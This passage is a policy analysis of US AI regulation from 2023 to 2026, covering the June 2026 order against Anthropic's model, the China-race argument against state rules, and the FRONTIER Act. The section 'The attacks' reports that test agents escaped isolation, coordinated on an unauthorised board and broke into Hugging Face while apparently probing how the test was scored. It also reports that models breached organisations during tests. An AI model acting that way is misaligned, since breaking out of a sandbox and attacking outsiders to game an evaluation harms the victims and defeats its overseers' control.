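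People outside the United States lost the most, and they had no say in the order. It covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Allied organisations lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, reports that Europeans were angry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. For two weeks the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He thought American companies would struggle to recruit abroad if the control lasted.

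Other developers noticed the suspension. On 26 June OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. Kessler told Congress that companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That threat makes the process hard to refuse. The control on model weights has been gone since November, so officials who want to restrict a model quickly would probably have to use a private letter again.

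### Concentration of power

Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down*, an essay from later that summer, that episodes like this one will gradually put AI under the control of intelligence agencies and "capricious political appointees". He thinks this will happen without officials plotting it, as each intervention responds to a real danger, draws protests and is only partly reversed. The June case fits this pattern well, since Anthropic's promises remained after the controls ended.

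According to Leicht, the next stage happens through the June executive order, which has the NSA decide which models count as a national security matter. Once the agency sees every powerful model weeks before release, it can delay one by taking longer over the tests, without formally blocking it. Because the designations will be secret, outsiders cannot check them, and the agency can claim that only it knows enough to judge. Developers go along because they fear something worse. Leicht adds that a government in control of the best AI could use it to watch for rivals and keep that control.

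He considers some securitisation inevitable and even desirable, so his proposals aim to spread the power. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to keep a central role in testing because Congress can oversee them more easily. An independent body could investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, with the power to demand evidence but not to regulate. He argues that Congress should pass a modest law soon, because laws written in a panic, such as the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 2001, tend to give the executive more power. He also wants private evaluators to become so good at testing models that the NSA cannot claim to be the only competent judge.

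The first proposal would not have helped much in June. Commerce is a civilian department, and its secretary still acted alone and without published standards. A law that set criteria or a recognised outside evaluator would have helped more, because the dispute was largely about how serious one report was.

The counterargument is that officials may have only hours to judge a threat they don't fully understand, and a rule that takes two months of public comment would come too late to stop an attacker who already has a serious jailbreak. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic was wrong to dismiss a legitimate concern, and the company did offer a new classifier and closer cooperation after the order. Leicht accepts that the dangers are real. Days before the letter, Amodei had himself argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky,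 with protection against political favouritism.

The need for speed justifies a quick order, but not letting the official who issues it decide alone how long it lasts. Congress could let an emergency restriction take effect at once and lapse after, say, two weeks unless the government showed its evidence to a judge, in secret if necessary. Under that rule Lutnick could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but to keep the order in force after 26 June he would have had to defend it to someone outside the administration.

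## The race with China as an argument against AI rules

Technology companies cited China as a reason not to regulate them before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that if they limited innovation in areas such as facial recognition, Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors", according to Transformer. In a later essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk that AI poses.

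### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a threshold borrowed from President Biden's executive order. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to test whether it could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down while it was still under the developer's control. Developers would not have needed a licence, as Wiener (2024) stressed in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two of the bill's opponents.

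Andreessen Horowitz ran the website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the website supplied a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, and that both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, owned stakes in OpenAI.

China was a smaller part of Andreessen Horowitz's case to Wiener himself. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the "worst time" to impose unproven burdens. The seven objections it listed were about start-ups, criminal and civil liability, California's economy, vague drafting, the shutdown requirement and open-source software. It mentioned China again as one of the places developers might move to.

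OpenAI used national security to argue that California should leave frontier models to the federal government. When the state's legislature was about to pass the bill, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that federal agencies should handle the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because they had the necessary experts. It said that a clear federal framework would also help the country keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China", and that states could deal with matters such as bias in hiring and deepfakes.

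Wiener answered that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a statement from his office, quotes him saying that testing models for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security". Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, had endorsed the bill. Wiener also said that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions. In response to the concern that companies would leave California, he said the bill would apply to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, arguing that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders.

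The legislature passed the bill despite the campaign. The state Senate vote in May was overwhelming, and the Assembly vote in late August was 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Opponents had already turned to Governor Gavin Newsom. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed."

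Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September without mentioning China. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while a large model would face strict standards even for trivial uses. He also rejected OpenAI's argument about who should regulate, disagreeing with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act.

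The China argument may still have influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047, since a governor chooses which reasons to publish. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he worried about curtailing innovation. But he could have feared losing companies to Texas without considering China. The veto is therefore weak evidence that invoking China defeats a rule. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor bill by Wiener that focuses on transparency.

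### The federal moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort to pass it in the Senate. A paper from his committee said that the country "must beat China in the AI race" and warned against adopting Europe's "command-and-control policies". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, gave the same reason for supporting the moratorium in Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025).

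Like the annual defence bill, the tax bill was a good way to pass something that might fail alone. Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes, and Trump wanted to sign it by 4 July. But Senate rules restrict such bills to budget matters, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that received money from a $42 billion broadband programme would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in a statement published by the committee (2025) that this forced states to choose between protecting consumers and connecting rural communities. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban.

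Republicans were divided too. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared that technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Cruz told his colleagues that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Blackburn could oppose the moratorium without disputing that there was a race with China. In a floor speech on 1 July, reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she listed the laws on privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states had acted instead. She had reached a compromise with Cruz and abandoned it less than 24 hours later. At about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn, Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins to strike the moratorium (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes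 to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* gives the hour). Cruz voted to strike it too. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he then blamed its defeat on a list of opponents that included China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but left out the many Republican governors, state legislators and attorneys general who had opposed it.

The vote makes the moratorium look more unpopular than it was, because its supporters gained nothing by voting for it once the compromise had collapsed. The tax bill passed only because Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie, according to Inside Privacy, so Republican leaders could not risk losing votes over AI.

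Still, this was a clear defeat for the China argument, even though a powerful chairman had used it within his own party, for a measure attached to a bill that Trump badly wanted, and Trump had praised the compromise version. Part of the trouble was that Cruz argued about who would lead the world in AI, while the moratorium also threatened state laws on deepfakes and consumer protection. Tennessee, for example, has a law against copying singers' voices without permission, and it is hard to see how that law helps China.

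### The order of December 2025

In December 2025 Trump tried to use an executive order to pre-empt state AI laws, that is, to displace them with federal policy, after the Senate had refused to do so. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, the order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

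Sacks had already used China to argue against an American rule in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. He said that Trump was right to cancel Biden's order because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." The December order was based on a similar premise about the states, that excessive state regulation would hold the country back in a race with its adversaries.

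A president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Justice Department has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had not passed a statute that clearly displaced state AI laws. The department could argue, as Andreessen Horowitz did against SB 1047, that a state law may not burden interstate trade far more than it benefits the state's residents. The firm cited a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork, in which a majority of the justices accepted that test. But the Court let California's pork rule stand, even though it affected farmers across the country.

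Wiener called the order "outrageous" and said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 had taken effect on 1 January as planned. New York had passed its own AI safety law in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois passed the country's first to require outside safety auditors, according to Senator Wiener's office. The order may have made legislators elsewhere more cautious, which would be hard to detect, but it did not stop states from legislating.

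### Testing the argument step by step

Opponents of AI rules argue, roughly, that rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so the Chinese developers catch up. These opponents believe the American lead keeps the country safe, so a rule meant to make people safer puts them in more danger.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his account, its supporters believe that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that deregulation wouldn't solve them. He says the policy assumes that a technological lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that going faster makes a country safer on balance, and he thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

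#### Rules cost time

SB 1047 would have burdened developers less than its opponents implied. The biggest developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. Most of the new burdens would have been legal, such as outside audits, certificates signed under penalty of perjury and the chance that the state attorney general would sue. Testing a model before release also delays the release more than it delays research, because the company can train its next model while the testers work.

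Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, because companies hesitate when they don't know what they may be liable for. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and one review found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This makes it plausible that a modest AI rule would do little harm to competitiveness. It is weaker evidence that the rule would make developers faster, since they replace their models every few months, while carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards.

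#### China does not pay the cost

Trump was wrong when he said on television in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails". Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. SB 1047 would not have required such approval.

Chinese rules mostly protect the government's control over information, though, and the 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Chinese rules do much less to address the risk that a model could help someone make a pathogen or might escape its developers' control. A Chinese developer therefore probably faced fewer binding duties on catastrophic risk than SB 1047 would have imposed, but more duties overall. The argument about speed depends on the total delay, which includes the time developers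 spend complying with political censorship.

China may also not be running the race that American companies describe. Transformer points out that AI+, the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This suggests that a lack of money and chips holds Chinese labs back more than rules do. The labs may still be racing, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

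#### The delay costs the lead

Even if American rules delay releases more than Chinese rules do, the United States falls behind only if the difference is greater than the lead it would have without either country's rules. If American testing took one month, China delayed nothing and the lead was six months, the lead would fall to five. Each release would be a month late, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next unless the rule also slowed research.

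The argument against rules is strongest when the American lead is very short. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that such a brief lead is not worth giving up permanent safeguards for. Someone who wants deregulation can use the same figure to argue that the United States cannot accept even a month's delay. They disagree about whether a slight lead at a particular moment could be decisive, which also divides people over chip exports. Abiri's figure comes from a 2025 report and may not describe the gap in late 2026.

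#### The lead keeps the country safe

An American lead in AI probably helps against some dangers, such as a Chinese military with better weapons or intelligence. It helps much less against dangers from American models, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to make a pathogen or a company losing control of its own system.

Abiri warns of cyber attacks and mass disinformation in the near term, AI help with biological weapons in the medium term, and AGI that nobody can control in the long term. He argues that deregulation removes a protection the country needs against each danger, such as checks on who is ordering synthetic DNA, tests of what a model can do, or liability for the harm it causes. He concludes that if every country deregulates to get ahead of the others, they all become more vulnerable.

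Trump's own administration accepted part of this argument in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Officials worried about what people could do with an American model and did not think its lead over rivals made it safe.

Abiri overstates his case when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" that countries will deploy AGI they cannot control, which nobody can know. His evidence that leads are brief also weakens the case for one of his remedies, testing at home. If dangerous abilities spread abroad within months, domestic testing can only delay their arrival, though a few months might be long enough for hospitals and banks to prepare.

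### The best case for light rules

The better competitive argument is for one modest national rule. After the moratorium failed, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that China had a coordinated national strategy while America would be burdening its companies with "a patchwork of conflicting state regulations." A company that has to meet fifty definitions of a dangerous model spends money on lawyers instead of engineers. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that this would hurt start-ups most, because the largest companies already have the lawyers.

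Rules written early can also become outdated. Andreessen Horowitz gave the example of American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which set a limit on computing speed that any modern smartphone exceeds. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the bill's threshold from 2027, but the firm complained that nothing in the bill limited how the agency could revise it. Newsom's objection that a small model might be the dangerous one concerns the same weakness in fixed thresholds.

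The most serious competitive worry is that American rules could send users to Chinese models. Many of those are free to download, and a state legislature has little control over a developer in Hangzhou. If an American rule made American models much slower or more expensive, more people would use models that no American official had tested, and the rule would make those people less safe. Cruz argues more broadly in the Senate Commerce Committee's *'We Must Do Both'* that the country that wins the AI race will spread its values.

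These are good reasons for Congress to write light, uniform rules, but poor reasons to stop the states from regulating for ten years with nothing in place of their rules, as the moratorium would have done. Blackburn had said that states should keep their laws until Congress passed its own, and Congress's record on privacy made her distrust reasonable. The worry about Chinese models also depends on how much a rule burdens developers. Few customers would leave an American developer because it had spent a few weeks testing whether a model could help someone make nerve agents.

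### Who pays to make the argument

Most of the evidence on lobbying comes from an article in Transformer, which draws on a paper that the article's journalist co-wrote with other critics of the race story. The article cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch.

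In its March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI also cited China as a reason to build more data centres and speed up the government's adoption of AI. It warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission described a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome.

Companies have also made this argument to voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 saying that the United States was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for more international cooperation on AI rules, Kelly accused him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

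In August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may spend without limit as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta started two super PACs, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere.

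All these companies would save money if the argument succeeded, which helps explain why so many audiences hear it. It is harder to show what the spending achieved. SB 1047 passed both chambers despite the campaign against it, and the moratorium failed even though many of the industry's best-connected investors supported it. The two successes, the veto and the December order, each needed only one person to agree.

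### Europe's delay and Trump's condition

The European Union postponed some of its AI rules in 2026, partly out of concern for competitiveness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a new law moved the AI Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. In the AI Continent Action Plan the year before, the European Commission had committed itself to becoming a global leader in AI and stressed the need to be more competitive. Like Washington, Europe treated rules as an obstacle to competing, but it wants to catch up with the United States as well as China, not protect a lead. The duties were also delayed because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The same law added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate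 imagery.

Trump's position on AI rules changed during autumn 2026, but his argument about China did not. In September he said that the only guardrail the United States needed was a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax" and said that people attacking AI were "playing right into the hands" of those who wanted to stop it, possibly including China.

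On 8 November, five days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, CBS broadcast an interview in which Ross Douthat asked Trump whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump said the risks were manageable and he would work with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. When Trump said China had no guardrails, Douthat replied that it had those of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi Jinping says becomes law there.

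Trump did not say how he would judge whether a rule would put the country second, or who would advise him. Almost any duty on developers slows them a little, so an opponent can claim that a bill does not meet his standard, whatever opinion polls show. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects that the need to survive a presidential veto will push the new Congress towards lighter rules than many of its members want. That pressure would apply to the FRONTIER Act and any other bill that puts duties on American developers. Their sponsors will probably have to show how long a required test takes, and that foreign companies selling in the United States must pass it too.

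## Bills to regulate AI developers inside the United States

The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days. The clearest earlier case of the government using national security to justify a duty on American AI developers is the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which lasted less than fifteen months. Congress has passed nothing similar, although members of both parties have proposed such duties and presented them as defence measures.

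### The reporting rule of 2023

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for letting a president make factories fill military orders first. It also lets the president demand information from companies to find out what the country's industries can produce. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Biden used this power to question AI developers.

His order covered what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were that a model might help people without expertise make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, might find and exploit software flaws automatically, or might evade human control through deception. Safety advocates had been warning about deceptive models for years, and the order made that danger a reason for using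 a defence law.

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

The department needed to know which companies to ask. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, but a company knows how much computing it is about to use. The order therefore set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. An H200 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so 25,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about 47 days at full speed, or between four and five months at a third of full speed, since real training runs are slower. No publicly known model had passed the threshold when Biden signed the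 order.

In January 2024 the White House said it had used the act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The reporting duty bound American developers, and Biden did not need a vote in Congress to impose it. But it only required reports, so, like CAISI's testing agreements, it could not stop a model's release.

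The defence statute also did not protect the rule from a hostile president. Some Republicans and business groups objected that Congress had never meant a law about wartime production to govern commercial software. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the whole order, saying that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so the reporting rule was revoked along with provisions unrelated to weapons.

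The threshold outlived the rule. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations, as do most of the bills described below.

### Two bills that would have let the government block a release

On 19 December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in the Senate. His co-sponsors were Republican Jerry Moran, independent Angus King, and Democrats Maggie Hassan and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. The bill would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to guard against the use of frontier models in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers would have had to report to the office, protect their models against theft and submit them for review before release, and the office could have stopped a release it judged too dangerous. Companies selling large amounts of computing power would have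 had to check who their customers were.

Despite the bill's title, its sponsors called the new body the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. They left bias, jobs and misinformation out of the bill, the subjects that had made Republicans suspicious of AI safety.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include nationalising the most advanced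 systems.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill mixes security, safety and ethics, and would put a nuclear agency in charge. It includes some security threats, such as terrorists or hostile states turning a model into a weapon. It also calls for tests for loss of control and for scheming (a model secretly working against its operators), and lists harm to civil liberties and the labour market among the risks.

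Romney's bill died when that Congress ended fifteen days later, and Romney left the Senate the same day. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had not become law by early December 2026, a month before it would also expire.

These failures are weak evidence against security framing. Romney had no time to get a vote, and perhaps never expected one. Both bills would also have let the government hold up a product, a far heavier burden than filing reports, so they might have failed however they were described. They do show that invoking American dominance and nuclear laboratories does not make heavy requirements on developers easy to pass.

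### Two data bills from one committee

Two privacy measures from 2024 allow a closer comparison because the House Energy and Commerce Committee handled both, and its chairwoman, Washington Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers, sponsored both. Bills on AI developers also usually go to that committee.

She wrote the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. It bars data brokers (companies that trade in personal information they did not collect directly from the people it describes) from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Sensitive data includes health records, precise location and private messages. The House passed the bill 414 to 0 in March 2024. Congress then added it to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which Biden signed five weeks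 after the House vote.

In April 2024 McMorris Rodgers and Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have limited the data that companies of almost every kind could collect, let people see and delete their data, and allowed them to sue. In June the sponsors cut its provisions on discrimination by algorithms, and civil rights groups turned against it. House Republican leaders disliked it too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled its vote on the bill at the last minute, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

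The foreign data law shows how quickly Congress can act when a rule names a foreign enemy. Members agreed unanimously to limit the personal data China may buy about Americans, though they had been unable to agree on what data companies such as Google may hold.

But the two bills differ in much more than their framing. The ban affected one kind of company and one kind of sale, while the privacy bill would have changed how most large businesses operate. It would also have displaced many state privacy laws, often the hardest issue to settle. In 2022 the same committee approved an earlier general privacy bill 53 to 2, but it never reached the House floor, partly because Californians did not want to lose their stronger state law.

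The ban also leaves most of the privacy problem in place. A broker can still sell a person's location history to an American insurer, for example. Advocates of general protection from surveillance got a law about only four countries, much as advocates of AI safety tests got controls on chips.

These two cases don't show whether a general rule would do better if its supporters talked about China. Supporters of the privacy bill could have argued that Beijing can't buy data that companies never collect, but that would not have made the bill any cheaper for business.

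### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the government. It would also have written CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, into law and given it $100 million a year. Congress had never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

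The draft would also have banned states from regulating how companies develop AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and it drew most of the opposition. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, rejected the ban and that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a generational mistake". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Democrats including Ted Lieu of California, who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

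Obernolte and Trahan responded by changing the substance of the draft. They split it into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. In July the House Science Committee approved the ones it received (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. He and Trahan limited its pre-emption of state law to the catastrophic risks the bill covers and left child safety, consumer protection and privacy to the states. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, then backed the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan attributes this change to the narrower pre-emption.

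### The attacks

Between the draft and the bill, on 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools, and these were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

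At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

National security arguments fit these events poorly because no foreign enemy was involved. The attacks came from American models that their own developers were running, and the developers had not meant to attack anyone. Keeping foreigners or Chinese companies away from the models would not have prevented the attacks. Safety advocates had warned about accidents like these, and officials could now point to victims.

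### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*FRONTIER Act*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets duties according to a company's size, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours |
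| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are good enough |

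Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Biden's order had covered much the same dangers.

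An auditor would check whether a company follows its own plan, while a licensed assessor would judge whether the plan is adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This partly answers the complaint that no public body had decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, but it is vague because the bill gives no figure like the one Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power. The assessors would propose their own methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve them. If an assessor recommended a correction, the company would have to say how it will respond. Later regulations would settle when the company has to make the correction.

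Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The duties would be binding on American companies and much stronger than anything the testing centre can now demand.

The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. So if a smaller model proved dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, the new office could not bring it under the rules by regulation.

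#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the company had released it. This provision looks like a response to the order against Anthropic, although the sponsors' announcement does not mention it.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to state its basis and what would end it, and the Secretary would have to send a copy to Congress within three days. A company could ask for a hearing, which Anthropic did not have in June, and the department would have to prove its case there. The provisional order could last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

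The protection is incomplete because no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. An order as short as the one in June would therefore have ended before a court could review it on any other grounds.

The bill says that no official, including the president, may use another law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future commerce secretary could cite the same danger to argue that export law still applies. The security argument would then let the government avoid the limits Congress had written for a safety emergency.

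#### Where China appears

The bill does not name China. It mentions national security only as a reason to keep information confidential, for example when a developer publishes an audit.

The bill's definitions would cover foreign companies that do business in the United States, but its heavier duties would not apply to many Chinese developers. Zhipu, for instance, has roughly $2 billion in funding, far less than the $10 billion in spending that triggers the strictest oversight. Opponents can therefore argue that the bill mostly burdens Americans. Its defenders can reply that the strictest duties apply only to companies that can easily afford them.

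### What the sponsors said

The same six people sponsored the June draft and the July bill, so their statements show what changed in seven weeks. The June statements come from FedScoop and MeriTalk, and the July statements come from *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

| Sponsor | June | July |
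|---|---|---|
| Trahan, Democrat | AI threatens "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" | Protect the public from catastrophic risks while keeping America competitive |
| Obernolte, Republican | Protect Americans from emerging risks and keep leading the world in AI | Protect Americans from catastrophic risk and remain the global leader |
| Erin Houchin, Republican of Indiana | Fifty different state laws would mean "falling behind China" | A system broke out of its developer's tests; guardrails help the country stay ahead of "our adversaries" |

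By July, safety was the main reason these members gave for having rules. None of the six used the phrase "national security" or named China in the July announcement. Obernolte and Trahan cited competition to reassure people that the rules would be light, and the sponsors defended a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, did not offer that reassurance and called the situation "a four-alarm fire."

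Houchin changed her argument most. She said that a system had escaped "just this week", almost certainly meaning the OpenAI agents, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Her bill would disclose them only in part. Developers would report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could ask for copies. The annual report to Congress would contain only anonymous totals.

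The attacks cannot explain why the bill exists. The June draft already required large developers to report incidents, and Houchin supported it before the attacks. The printed text of the FRONTIER Act dates from 22 July, two days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The attacks gave Houchin a better example and may have given undecided colleagues a reason to support the bill.

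Support for the bill grew afterwards, from five co-sponsors in July to eleven by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Members of Congress also began writing bills about this danger. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed letting victims sue when an AI agent hacks them. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, named his bill the Stop Rogue AI Act.

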